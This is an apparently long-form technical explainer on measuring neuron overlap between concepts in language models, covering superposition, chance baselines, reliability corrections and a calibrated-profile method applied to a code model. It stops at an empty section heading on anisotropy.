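# Distinguishing superposed concepts from spurious overlap in the neuron activations of language models

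## What does it mean for two concepts to share neurons or directions?

A common way to compare two concepts is to feed a language model texts about each and count the neurons that respond to both. The count is often high. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) reports that in GPT-2, the two classes of the IMDB dataset, positive and negative film reviews, share more than 60 percent of their most responsive neurons (the top 30 percent for each class). The paper presents this overlap as evidence that single neurons encode several concepts. They may, but the overlap could also have causes unrelated to how the network represents film reviews.

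### Inside a language model

To predict the next piece of a text, a language model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a list of numbers (a vector) for each token. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two blocks. The attention block moves information between token positions, and then the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, processes each position separately. Each block adds its output to its input vector, so each position carries a running total, called the residual stream, through all the layers.

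The neurons are in the MLP. In GPT-2, which much of this research still uses, a neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream and applies a fixed function that maps most negative sums close to zero. The result is one number, the neuron's activation. The MLP multiplies each activation by that neuron's output vector and adds the resulting vectors to the residual stream.

Newer models such as Llama and Gemma have gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two quantities. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) writes the activation of neuron i as σ(gᵢ)·uᵢ, where gᵢ and uᵢ are different weighted sums of the same input and σ is the fixed curve. Since uᵢ can be negative, a gated neuron can have large positive or large negative activations, and Shabalin and Piotrowski count it as two features, one per sign. A researcher who counts only positive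 activations can therefore get a different overlap from one who counts absolute values.

The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, or 36,864 in all. Google's Gemma-2-2B has 239,616, according to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026). LLaMA-2-70B, at the upper end of the models Ait Hou and Hwa examined in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026), has 80 layers of 28,672 neurons, or about 2.3 million.

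The activations of one layer at one token position form an activation vector, with one dimension per neuron. To compare two such vectors, researchers usually start with the dot product, which multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. Cosine similarity is the dot product divided by the lengths of both vectors, so it depends only on the angle between them. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles (orthogonal vectors) and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. For example, the vectors u = (3, 4), v = (4, 3) and w = (4, −3) all have length 5. The dot product of u and v is 12 + 12 = 24, so their cosine similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. The dot product of u and w is 12 − 12 = 0, so their cosine similarity is 0, even though v and w have the same magnitude on each neuron. A researcher who counts shared neurons by size of response would therefore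 find that u overlaps completely with both v and w, while one who uses cosine similarity would find that it overlaps only with v.

A direction is a weighted combination of neurons, and a property may lie along a direction without having a neuron of its own. There is no reason to expect properties to line up with individual coordinates in the residual stream, because one could rotate those coordinates and adjust the surrounding weights to match without changing the network's outputs. MLP neurons differ because the activation function acts on each one separately, which singles out the neuron axes. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) calls this a privileged basis. It encourages features to line up with neurons but does not guarantee that they will.

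### Concepts and features

Here, a concept is a property that the researcher names in advance, and a feature is a property that the network represents. The two need not match. For example, a researcher who collects sentences about "fairness" will probably include some about dividing food, even-handed judges and the rules of games. The network may have a separate feature for each of these topics, or a single broad one for moral judgement of any kind.

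Nobody has a fully satisfactory definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and wrote with one in mind. Under that definition, a feature is roughly a property to which a sufficiently large network would dedicate a neuron, which is hard to check in the network being studied. This matters because every overlap measurement starts from concepts, while superposition is a claim about features, so using overlap as evidence of superposition requires an argument that the concepts are features.

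### Polysemantic neurons

A polysemantic neuron responds to several apparently unrelated concepts. The observation is older than language models. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces it to a 2016 paper on image classifiers and possibly to Geoffrey Hinton's work of 1981. Neuroscientists call a similar phenomenon mixed selectivity. A typical example, cited in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026), is a neuron in the image classifier ResNet50 that responds to both lipstick and wild boars.

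Much of this definition depends on what counts as "unrelated". *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis et al., 2022) describes a case where the word can be used with confidence, in which the features are statistically independent and do not interact in the process that produced the data. Very few pairs of features in ordinary text meet that standard.

Polysemantic neurons seem to be common, though how common depends on the test. Lawrence Chan cites an attempt to have GPT-4 explain the roughly 307,000 neurons of the largest GPT-2. Its short explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of them, though a neuron can fail that test for other reasons, such as tracking one thing that is hard to put into words. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested how easily one can tell apart the texts that activate different units. On their strongest activations, neurons in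 Gemma 3 4B did about as well as the units of a transcoder, a second network trained to imitate the MLP with only a few units active at a time. Across the whole range of activations, the neurons did noticeably worse. A cut-off as generous as the top 30 percent probably includes many of those weaker, more mixed responses.

### Superposition and the toy models of 2022

Superposition is one explanation of polysemantic neurons. On this account, the network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions cannot all be at right angles and instead overlap a little. Earlier work had suggested the idea, and Elhage and colleagues, mostly at the AI company Anthropic, showed it happening in networks small enough to inspect completely.

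They generated lists x of n feature values, each value being zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network had to squeeze the list into m dimensions, with m smaller than n, and then rebuild it:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is a list of adjustable offsets. Column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction that the network gives to feature i. Before the ReLU, the reconstruction of feature i is

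‖Wᵢ‖² xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ) xⱼ + bᵢ

The sum in the middle is interference, the false signal that other active features produce because their directions are not orthogonal to Wᵢ.

When the network had five features to represent in two dimensions, and the features were rarely zero, it kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse, meaning that each was usually zero, it kept all five and arranged them as a pentagon. Sparsity helps because features that seldom occur together seldom interfere, and the ReLU, with a slightly negative offset, removes much of the remaining interference. Without the ReLU, the network never represented more features than it had dimensions. In a larger run with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the network used half a dimension per feature over a wide range of sparsity, by placing features in pairs that pointed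 in opposite directions.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three colours represented as directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart: red at (1, 0), green at (−1/2, √3/2) and blue at (−1/2, −√3/2). The dot products of pure red with the three directions are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. A ReLU sets the two negative values to zero, which recovers red exactly. Ambiguity arises when all three colours can be present at once. A dark red with one third red and no green or blue maps to (1/3, 0), and so does a salmon with full red, two thirds green and two thirds blue, so no later step can tell them apart. The ambiguity disappears if at most two colours can occur at once.

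The toy models proved that superposition can occur, and Elhage and colleagues were explicit that they did not know how far the results would carry over to real networks. Later work has also tightened the definition. A September 2026 survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, adopts a version from Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. A set of features F is in superposition if it meets two conditions:

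1. Interference: for every feature i in F there is another feature j in F with wᵢ·wⱼ ≠ 0, where wᵢ and wⱼ are their directions.
2. Recoverability: a single decoder, that is, a rule for turning the activation vector back into feature values, achieves Rᵢ² ≥ 1 − ε for every i in F. Rᵢ² measures how much of the variance of feature i the decoder explains, and ε is a tolerance fixed in advance.

The second condition excludes directions that overlap so much that the features' values can't be recovered. A set with no more features than dimensions can satisfy both conditions, so it takes a count of more recoverable features than dimensions to establish the stronger claim that the network represents more features than can fit at right angles. Two concepts with overlapping, readable directions are compatible with that claim but don't establish it.

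### Why a polysemantic neuron need not mean superposition

Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents feature A along (1, 1)/√2 and feature B along (1, −1)/√2. When only A is present, with value √2, the activation vector is (1, 1). When only B is present, with the same value, the vector is (1, −1). Neuron 1 outputs 1 in both cases, so it is polysemantic if A and B are unrelated. But the features are not in superposition, because there are only two of them in two dimensions and their directions are orthogonal, with a dot product of (1 − 1)/2 = 0. The sum of the two neurons' outputs divided by √2 gives the value of A, and neuron 1's output minus neuron 2's, divided by √2, gives the value of B. This works even when both features are present with value √2, since the vector is then (2, 0) and both calculations give √2. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees would align each feature with its own neuron.

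The example works only if neuron 2 can go negative, because two vectors without negative entries are orthogonal only if no neuron is active in both. If a ReLU clipped neuron 2 at zero, B would become (1, 0), whose cosine with (1, 1) is 0.71. So in real MLPs, orthogonal features that share neurons require gated neurons, or neurons with a resting activation that a feature can lower as well as raise.

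Superposition implies polysemanticity in an MLP layer, but not in every part of a model. If an MLP layer represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons must take part in more than one feature. Others may still represent a single feature, as Bereska and Gavves (2024) illustrate in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*. Superposition can also occur in word embeddings and the residual stream, which have no neurons in the strict sense and hence no polysemantic ones.

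Researchers and grant-makers kept treating "superposition" and "polysemanticity" as synonyms. In response, *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* (Chan, 2024) described three ways neurons can become polysemantic without superposition.

One is the rotated arrangement just described. Chan suggests several reasons why training might produce it despite the pressure for features to align with neurons. Training may stop at a solution that is good but untidy, features that nearly always occur together may end up on one neuron, or the calculation may require neurons that mix features. For example, a small network can multiply x by y using the identity xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4, and Chan found weights of roughly this form in a network with four neurons. A researcher who varied x and y one at a time would see neurons that respond to both and might call them polysemantic, although the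 problem has only two dimensions. Lecomte and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, add that neurons can also become polysemantic by chance. Random starting weights can assign several features to one neuron, and training then strengthens the arrangement, even in networks with enough dimensions for every feature to have its own.

Another possibility is that features do not correspond to directions. Chan cites the Polytope Lens paper, in which scaling the activations of one layer in an image classifier changed its label for a picture from "cougar" to "fire screen". If the label depended only on direction, scaling should not have changed it. The last possibility is that a network could memorise answers in something like a lookup table, packed into the binary digits of its numbers, without any meaningful features. Chan thinks the known constructions of this kind are too contrived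 for training to produce.

Chan had not demonstrated any of this in a real language model, and expected superposition to account for a substantial share of polysemantic neurons. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has yet measured how much each explanation contributes in a trained network.

### Five explanations for a measured overlap

The measured overlap between two concepts also depends on the prompts and the formula used to calculate it, which Chan's list leaves out. Five explanations account for most cases, and more than one can hold for the same pair of concepts.

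If superposition is responsible for the overlap, the two features should be separately readable, and activating one should produce a faint false signal of the other. Based on the toy models, the overlap should also be small and have little to do with meaning. A standard bound says that among n directions of equal length in d dimensions, the largest cosine, ignoring sign, is at least √((n − d)/(d(n − 1))). For ten times as many features as GPT-2 has neurons in a layer (n = 30,720, d = 3,072), this is about 0.017, so fitting in that many features does not require a cosine of 0.6 between any two concepts. However, Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to compress records of which of 10,000 common words occur together in passages of Wikipedia, and words that often occur together received related directions. The interference is useful in this case because "December" helps to reconstruct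 "Christmas". Superposition can therefore produce overlap that follows meaning under strong compression or with a training penalty on large weights.

If features are orthogonal but rotated away from the neuron axes, they should share many neurons, the cosine between their directions should be near zero, and a rotation should separate them. With more features than dimensions, no rotation can separate them all. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) rotate the weights of MLP neurons until their effect concentrates on a few words of the vocabulary, and recover sparse, interpretable directions. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* goes further and treats polysemanticity as a simple consequence of the freedom to choose coordinates, while granting that the fixed activation function pulls meaning towards single neurons. That pull looks fairly strong. In *Language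 Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) could control a model's subject–verb agreement through about a hundred neurons, which would be surprising if the neuron axes were arbitrary.

The two concepts may also share a real component. The Effective Altruism Forum post *what are polysemantic neurons* considers whether a neuron in an image classifier that responds to cars and cats might represent sleekness. If it did, snakes and ferrets should activate it too, but they did not. Similarly, if "fairness" and "loyalty" share neurons in a language model because both involve moral judgement, then sentences about honesty should activate those neurons, sentences about train timetables should not, and the overlap should persist when the prompts are completely reworded.

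Two concepts can overlap in a model's activations because their prompts share wording or context. A neuron that responds both to lenders and to riversides may simply respond to the word "bank", a possibility that Ait Hou and Hwa set out to test. Overlap caused by a shared word should persist when the word is used in a different sense and shrink when a synonym replaces it. Prompt templates can also create overlap, since any two concepts placed after the same opening, such as "The man felt that it was", will have that context in common.

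Overlap that is an artefact of measurement would appear between almost any two concepts, even pairs chosen at random, and its size would change with the threshold or formula used. The simplest source is neurons that are active on nearly everything. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem when they searched ten million prompts for groups of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that work together. Neurons that appear often also co-occur often, even without any specific relationship, so the researchers replaced the raw co-occurrence counts with a score for how far each count exceeded what the two neurons' individual frequencies would produce by chance. They also set aside 17 "always on" neurons, each of which ranked among the five most influential in its layer on more than a fifth of all prompts.

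## How much overlap would chance produce, and how repeatable is the measurement?

Interpreting an overlap of, say, 60 percent requires two other numbers: the overlap that the same procedure would give for unrelated concepts (the floor) and the overlap between two independent measurements of a single concept (the ceiling). The ceiling is needed because a noisy method will not pick exactly the same neurons each time. Both numbers depend on how the researcher picks the neurons.

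### Picking neurons and scoring the overlap

The simplest rule assigns a neuron to a concept if its average activation on the concept's sentences exceeds a fixed threshold. Some concepts then get many more neurons than others, which makes their overlaps hard to compare. Most researchers therefore rank the neurons and keep the top k or the top fraction f.

Ranking neurons by average activation favours those with large activations on all text. An effect size corrects for this by subtracting the neuron's average on other sentences from its average on the concept's sentences, then dividing by the neuron's usual spread. Average precision measures how well the neuron would work as a detector. To compute it, we sort all the sentences from highest to lowest activation. At each sentence that contains the concept, we note what share of the sentences up to that point contain it, and then we average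 those shares. If two of four sentences contain the concept and the neuron puts them in first and third place, its average precision is (1 + 2/3)/2 = 0.83. Over many sentences, a neuron that sorts at random scores roughly the share of all sentences that contain the concept.

If two sets of k neurons have m in common, their overlap is m/k as a share, or m/(2k − m) as a Jaccard index, which divides m by the number of distinct neurons across both sets. Two sets of 100 with 50 in common have a share of 0.50 and a Jaccard index of 0.33, so figures from different papers often need converting. Cosine similarity between the two full lists of scores needs no cut-off.

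The overlap measured between two concepts can depend more on how dimensions are ranked than on the concepts themselves. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) ranked the 768 dimensions of word vectors in multilingual BERT, an older model, by their relevance to grammatical attributes such as number and tense. Ranking by the difference between class averages gave number in Spanish and number in French 70 of their top 100 dimensions in common. With a method that picks dimensions one by one to suit a probabilistic classifier, there was almost no overlap between languages.

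In newer work too, different scoring methods pick out mostly different neurons. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* ranks parts of a model by their effect on the answer, estimated in two ways. For the same task, the two resulting sets of neurons had a Jaccard index of only 0.16. For whole attention heads and MLP blocks, the index was 0.23, well below the 0.56 that one of the methods gave between two different tasks. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) looks for neurons that predict false answers to medical questions and compares two ways of scoring activations. In four comparisons, the two lists of the top 50 neurons shared one to four neurons.

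### The overlap of two random sets

Two random sets of k neurons from a model with n neurons share k²/n neurons on average, because each neuron in one set has a k/n chance of being in the other. With f = k/n, that is a fraction f of each set. The union contains about (2f − f²)n neurons, so the Jaccard index is about f²/(2f − f²) = f/(2 − f). Three random sets share k³/n² neurons on average, and their joint Jaccard index is about f²/(3 − 3f + f²).

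| Fraction selected | Share in common, two sets | Jaccard, two sets | Jaccard, three sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.00003 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.026 | 0.0009 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.053 | 0.0037 |
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.176 | 0.041 |
| 40% | 0.40 | 0.250 | 0.082 |

In the BERT example, two random sets would share about 100²/768 = 13 dimensions on average, with a standard deviation of about 3, so an overlap of 70 is far more than chance would produce. The overlap between two random sets follows the hypergeometric distribution, which gives exact probabilities. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) uses this distribution for sets of attention heads and finds p-values below 10⁻¹⁴. Such low p-values rule out random selection, but few people would have expected a trained model to select at random.

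Multiples of chance are also hard to compare across cut-offs. *RACE* (2026) selects neurons for reasoning, code and general text, and scores how many MLP neurons all three have in common. The Jaccard index rises from 0.085 for the top 1 percent to 0.137 for the top 10 percent, which looks like more sharing. Chance rises much faster, so the multiple of chance falls from about 2,500 to 37. Kuncheva, in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, proposed a correction for a related problem, the stability of the variables that a program picks for a classifier when its data change. The index subtracts the chance overlap and rescales:

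(m − k²/n) / (k − k²/n)

It is 0 at chance and 1 for identical sets. For Spanish and French number it is (70 − 13)/(100 − 13) = 0.66.

The corresponding chance level for cosines depends on the number of dimensions, d. The squared coordinates of a vector of length 1 add up to 1, so in a random direction they average 1/d each. If the axes are rotated so that one lies along a fixed direction, the cosine between that direction and a random one is the random vector's coordinate on that axis. The cosine therefore has an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√d. For the 3,072 neurons in a layer of the smallest GPT-2, the standard deviation is 0.018, and about 95 percent of random pairs have cosines between −0.036 and 0.036. These figures assume that all directions are equally likely, which is far from true of real activation vectors.

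### Why the real floor can be higher or lower

All these formulas assume that every neuron has the same chance of selection. In practice some neurons vary so much that they make the list for almost any concept. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 neurons each have a 50 percent chance of being in the top 1,000 for any concept, and the other 9,000 compete for the remaining 500 places, with a chance of 5.6 percent each. Two unrelated concepts will then share about

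1,000 × 0.5² + 9,000 × 0.056² ≈ 278 neurons,

although k²/n is only 100. More generally, if neuron i has probability pᵢ of selection and the two selections are otherwise independent, the expected overlap is Σpᵢ² = k²/n + n·Var(p). Any inequality between neurons raises the floor.

*SelectInfer* (2026) takes the 40 percent of neurons with the largest absolute activations in each layer of Llama-3.2-3B, separately for question answering, summarisation and German–English translation. Any two tasks share 68 to 72 percent of these neurons, and all three share about 60 percent. Independent random selection would give 40 and 16 percent. But if a quarter of all neurons were in the top 40 percent for every task, and random neurons filled the remaining places, two tasks would share 70 percent and three would share 64 percent. This calculation assumes nothing specific to any pair of tasks, yet its results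 are close to the measured values. Similarly, the two classes of film review in GPT-2 share 60 percent of their top 30 percent of neurons. A core of 15 or 16 percent of all neurons that respond strongly to all text would be enough to produce that overlap.

Ranking each concept against all the others has the opposite effect. With five concepts and equally many sentences for each, a neuron might respond equally to concepts A and B and to nothing else. Half of the sentences that activate it most are about B, so its average precision for A is about 0.5. A neuron that responds only to A scores 1. If A and B each have enough exclusive neurons, the shared neuron drops out of the top lists for both, even though it responds to A just as strongly. When only two concepts are ranked against each other by difference in means, overlap is impossible, because a neuron with a higher mean activation on A has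 a lower one on B. This probably contributes to the far-below-chance overlaps between personality traits in *Psychological Concept Neurons* (Harada and Hamada, 2026), which notes that its selection does not search for shared neurons.

### Better baselines

A better estimate of chance overlap comes from running the whole procedure on data that lacks the relationship of interest. Researchers can create such data by pooling the sentences about the concepts with the comparison sentences and reassigning the labels at random. They then repeat the ranking and the cut-off, and record the overlap. Doing this a thousand times shows the range of overlap to expect by chance. Shuffling the labels leaves the activations unchanged, so neurons that vary a lot in the original data also vary a lot in the shuffled data.

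Shuffling can also reveal overlap caused by a shared comparison set. Researchers often subtract the same comparison set C from two concepts A and B. If all three sets are the same size and contain only noise, A − C and B − C still have a correlation of 0.5 on average, because half the variance of each comes from C. A shuffle that keeps one comparison set for both concepts will reproduce this 0.5, while a formula based on random directions predicts zero.

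Researchers choose what to shuffle based on the claim they are testing. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) shuffles the domain labels of whole tasks 10,000 times to test whether tasks from one domain share more neurons than tasks from different domains. The same approach can be applied to tables of dissimilarities.

Shuffled groups of sentences have no common topic, however, and any coherent topic might activate neurons that a jumble would not, so randomly chosen real concepts are a better baseline. If "fairness" overlaps with "loyalty" no more than with "gardening", using prompts of similar length and style, the overlap is not evidence that the shared neurons represent anything moral. *Readable but Not Controllable* randomizes the neurons instead of the concepts. Random sets of neurons, as large as the selected ones, separated true from false medical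 answers with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.86. (The AUROC is the probability that a false answer scores higher than a true one, so 0.5 is guessing.) Detecting false answers well is therefore weak evidence that the selected neurons are special.

Another baseline is the overlap in an untrained network with the same architecture and random weights. This network has learned nothing about the concepts, so its overlap comes from the prompts, the architecture and the overlap calculation. It cannot show how much of a trained network's overlap comes from neurons that learned to respond to everything, so it only supplements the other baselines.

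### Neurons shared across languages

*Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (Riemenschneider and Frank, 2025) shows how much the choice of baseline for overlap matters. The study used 200 word senses, such as "earthquake" and "joy". For each, the researchers collected 100 to 1,000 English Wikipedia sentences containing the word in that sense and 1,000 without it, then machine-translated them all into the other languages. They ranked the MLP neurons of BLOOM-560M, a multilingual model, by average precision for each concept in each language. By the end of training, two languages shared on average about a sixth (roughly 83) of their top 500 neurons for the same concept.

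Riemenschneider and Frank call the measured overlap substantial given the model's more than 200 million MLP parameters, but they do not give a chance level. Chance overlap depends on the number of neurons, not parameters. The model has 24 layers of 4,096 neurons, or 98,304 in total. Each neuron has 1,024 incoming and 1,024 outgoing weights, which is consistent with the parameter count. Two random sets of 500 neurons would share on average 500²/98,304, or about 2.5, so the measured overlap is about 33 times chance.

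Two random sets of 500 neurons drawn from a common pool of 3,000 would also share about 500²/3,000 = 83. If 3 percent of the model's neurons happened to be good at telling any kind of topical sentence from the rest, they could account for the whole overlap without encoding any particular concept. Comparing "earthquake" in Spanish with "joy" in Chinese would test this, but the published score covers only the same concept in two languages. Using translated sentences adds another complication, because a neuron that separates these particular earthquake sentences from the others by accident, perhaps because many of them contain dates, will probably do so in every language.

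Other results in the study make it less likely that a generic pool explains all of the overlap. The overlap was small early in training and grew. It was greatest in layers 10 to 17, not in the first layers, where shared word fragments would increase overlap most. Riemenschneider and Frank also fixed the 500 neurons for a concept at their typical values for that concept and let the model write from an empty prompt. After 10,000 training steps, fixing the neurons found with Spanish earthquake sentences produced Spanish text about earthquakes. After 400,000 steps, the same procedure still produced text about earthquakes, but mostly in English. Generic topic neurons should not make the model write about earthquakes in particular. However, the intervention used all 500 neurons, so it is unclear how many of the 83 shared ones matter.

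### Reliability and the ceiling

Noise can make overlap look too low. Suppose two concepts use the same 1,000 of 100,000 neurons, but each measurement is so noisy that only half of its top 1,000 are correct. About 250 of the correct neurons will appear in both lists, plus two or three others by chance, so the measured overlap is about 25 percent when the true overlap is 100 percent. Two measurements of the same concept would also overlap by only about 25 percent, so that is the most overlap we could expect this method to find between different concepts. Researchers would have to measure one of the concepts twice to discover this limit.

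Spearman (1904), in *The Proof and Measurement of Association between two things*, worked out the corresponding rule for correlations. Write each neuron's measured score for concept A as its true score plus an error. The reliability of the measurement, r_A, is the share of the variance of the measured scores that comes from the true ones, and one can estimate it by correlating two independent measurements. If the errors for A and B are independent of each other and of the true scores, they add nothing on average to the covariance between the two lists, but they do increase the variance of each. The observed correlation is therefore

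r_observed = r_true × √(r_A × r_B)

and dividing it by √(r_A × r_B) recovers the true one. This is the correction for attenuation.

If two concepts' true scores across neurons correlate at 0.90, but the scores are measured with reliabilities of 0.40 and 0.50, the observed correlation will be about 0.90 × √(0.40 × 0.50) = 0.40, which a researcher might describe as weak sharing. Dividing the observed correlation by √0.20 = 0.447 brings it back to about 0.90. Collecting more data also reduces the gap. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of m measurements, each with reliability r, as mr/(1 + (m − 1)r). With four times as many prompts, the two reliabilities would rise to 0.73 and 0.80, and the observed correlation to 0.69.

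The ceiling can also confirm that a low correlation is real. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) examines which questions models start to answer differently when irrelevant text is added to the prompt, and finds that the patterns are nearly uncorrelated between models. On one of the benchmarks, MMLU-Pro, each of the eight models reproduced its own pattern with a reliability of at least 0.75, so noise could not explain the lack of agreement. This conclusion is not possible when reliability is too low. *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* (2026) treats a small correlation as uninformative if the reliability of the measured effects of attention heads is below 0.3.

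The correction magnifies any remaining error when it divides by a small number. In *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*, Schumacker repeats warnings from earlier work that corrected values are unsuited to hypothesis tests and do not replace precise measurement. The errors may also not be independent, for instance because both measurements use the same sentences. Vicidomini (2026) estimated the size of this effect in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, which finds the direction that separates true from false statements in each of 33 categories of fact and tests whether the cosines between these directions form the same pattern in 14 models. For one pair of models, using the same sentences in both raised the agreement by 0.035. The reliabilities were between 0.76 and 0.92, and the average agreement after correction was 0.80. Vicidomini treats corrected values above 1 as a sign that the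 assumptions have failed.

Overlap between lists of neurons from single prompts would have a very low ceiling, because the lists vary so much even within one task. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* selects the 10 percent of neurons with the greatest estimated effect, then identifies those that appear in at least half of the lists. In the median case, these recurring neurons made up only about 4 percent of an example's list. For attention heads and MLP blocks, the figure was 78 or 89 percent, depending on the method.

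### Calibrated concept profiles

*Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) includes in its measurement both a floor, the overlap expected by chance, and a ceiling, set by how repeatable the measurement is. The model is OpenCoder-1.5B, a code language model with 147,456 neurons, and the concepts are elements of Python, such as the "for" loop or the function "len". Code is convenient because a parser can identify the role a word plays.

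Wilam lists the factors that vary around a construct, including variable names, nesting, length and neighbouring constructs, and measures how often each value occurs in 253,398 Python files. A program then writes prompts by drawing every factor at roughly those rates and logs each draw, so that anyone can say exactly which population of prompts the result describes. With prompts written from a template, the result may depend on details of the template nobody considered, while prompts taken from existing code give the researcher no control over what varies.

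Wilam uses three sets of prompts. In set A, the construct plays its role, such as "for" at the start of a loop. Set B has the same word in a comment, a string or part of a name, or in a different grammatical role. Set C is ordinary code. For each neuron, Wilam averages the activation at the construct's first token over set A and subtracts the average over set B. This removes the neuron's response to the word itself.

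Before averaging, Wilam converts each activation x to z = (x − μ₀)/σ₀, where μ₀ and σ₀ are the neuron's mean and spread on the ordinary code in set C. A difference of 0.5 becomes 2 units for a neuron whose activation normally varies by 0.25, and 0.05 units for one that varies by 10. This counters the tendency of high-variance neurons to appear on every list. Wilam calculates μ₀ and σ₀ separately for 20 kinds of position, defined by the type of token and how far into the prompt it is, because a neuron's activation may be low on keywords and high on names. The resulting list of 147,456 numbers is the construct's profile, and the 5 percent of neurons with the largest values (7,373) are its carriers.

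To measure repeatability, Wilam draws the prompts twice. Each draw has 720 prompts in A and 720 in B. The two draws, called twins, use the same eight basic shapes of the construct but different surroundings. The distance between the twins' profiles, √(2(1 − cosine)), is the unit of noise, and the overlap between their carriers is the ceiling.

Wilam runs nine checks before interpreting the results. Two of them must pass for the interpretation to go ahead, and the other seven limit what one can conclude. Some checks need the activations for individual prompts, which Wilam stored for only 31 constructs.

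| Check | Constructs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do the two draws agree? | 188 | Median cosine 0.986 |
| How many prompts does a stable profile need? | 31 | Median 56 of 720 |
| Does prompt length matter? | 31 | For a median 2.4% of a construct's neurons, but 49% for "for" and 55% for "with" |
| Does the mix of surroundings matter? | 188 | Yes, by a median 2.34 units of noise |
| Are the error margins wide enough? | 188 | Too narrow for 33 constructs |
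| Do A and B contain the same neighbouring constructs? | 8 | No; correcting this moves "for" by 2.95 units of noise and "with" by 5.50 |
| Does a profile remain after shuffling the A and B labels? (must succeed) | 31 | Real profile 10.7 times the null's 95th percentile |
| Do two halves of one set give a "profile"? (must succeed) | 31 | Real profile 12.8 times the null's 95th percentile |
| Does the minimum allowed value of σ₀ matter? | 188 | Hardly, by at most 0.035 units of noise |

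The shuffled labels and split halves show that the profiles are not noise. In the fourth check, however, changing the mix of surroundings moves a typical profile more than twice as far as drawing new prompts does. A profile of the "for" loop is therefore specific to the mixture of code it was measured in.

Nineteen of the 188 constructs dropped out because the model's tokenizer did not consistently give them the same first token in both sets. Wilam compared the carriers for the other 169. Two sets would share 5 percent of their carriers by chance, but that is a poor baseline here, because two draws for the same construct shared 28 percent even in the untrained network, whose weights are random. At the first saved checkpoint of training, they shared 84 percent. Linear probes have a similar problem, since a probe on the neurons of one layer in the untrained network could tell set A from set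 B with a median accuracy of 80 percent.

In the trained model, "for" as a loop and "for" inside a comprehension (a compact way to build a list or similar object) shared 25 to 27 percent of their carriers, against a ceiling of 87 percent for the loop. An indented "for" and one at the left margin are different tokens with nearly unrelated input vectors, yet they shared 49 percent of their carriers, against ceilings of 84 and 85 percent. So neither the token nor its role alone determines the carriers.

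The 25 percent overlap is five times the simple chance level, but the correct chance level is probably higher. Wilam found that the loop's carriers are concentrated among neurons that also carry many other constructs, where they are up to five times as common as they would be if distributed evenly. If the comprehension's carriers are concentrated in the same way, two otherwise independent sets would share between 5 and 25 percent. Dividing by each neuron's own spread has reduced this problem but not removed it.

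Wilam then grouped the constructs by how many carriers each of the 14,196 pairs shares and compared the groups with known categories, using 1,000 shuffles of the labels as the null. The groups matched the 69 exception classes (Python's names for types of error) and the 12 warning classes perfectly, and the built-in functions and types fairly well. Of the grammatical families, only the four kinds of comprehension stood out. Statements did not separate from expressions, and compound statements such as "if" and "while" did not form a group. A plausible reason is that exceptions occur in very similar places, typically after "raise" or "except", whereas compound statements have no such uniform pattern in the code. The result was the same when Wilam used one μ₀ and σ₀ per neuron for all positions, although that choice changes which neurons are listed.

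The carriers also affect the output. For 16 constructs whose grammar dictates a later token, setting the carriers to zero raised the model's prediction error on that token by a median of 0.40 nats more than zeroing random sets of the same size. A nat is a unit of prediction error, and an increase of 0.40 nats means that the probability of the correct token falls by about a third. But only 8 of the 16 carrier sets raised the error more than every one of 320 random sets.

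This design still overestimates repeatability. Both draws use the same eight shapes, so their disagreement reflects only the surroundings and not the choice of shapes. When Wilam used this repeatability estimate to correct agreement for noise, the result exceeded 1 for about 150 of the 188 constructs, which is the warning sign Vicidomini describes. Wilam therefore calculates error margins by resampling the shapes.

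A measurement that is repeatable on one checkpoint of a model also does not carry over to later checkpoints. In *Representational drift in a code model* (2026), Wilam followed the same constructs through two trillion tokens of training, and all 169 sets of carriers were still changing at the end. Removing the neurons that had carried a construct at 84 billion tokens did no more measurable harm to the final model than removing random neurons, although the current carriers mattered more than at any earlier point. A measured overlap between two concepts therefore applies only to one checkpoint, and comparing concept A at one checkpoint with concept B at another would underestimate their overlap.

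So far, these results cover one model and one programming language. For ordinary language, Wilam suggests replacing the parser with a program that tags each word's role, and defining what counts as using each word outside that role. That seems feasible for "bank" but is harder for "fairness", because a text can be about fairness without using the word.

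## How does anisotropy make unrelated concepts look similar?

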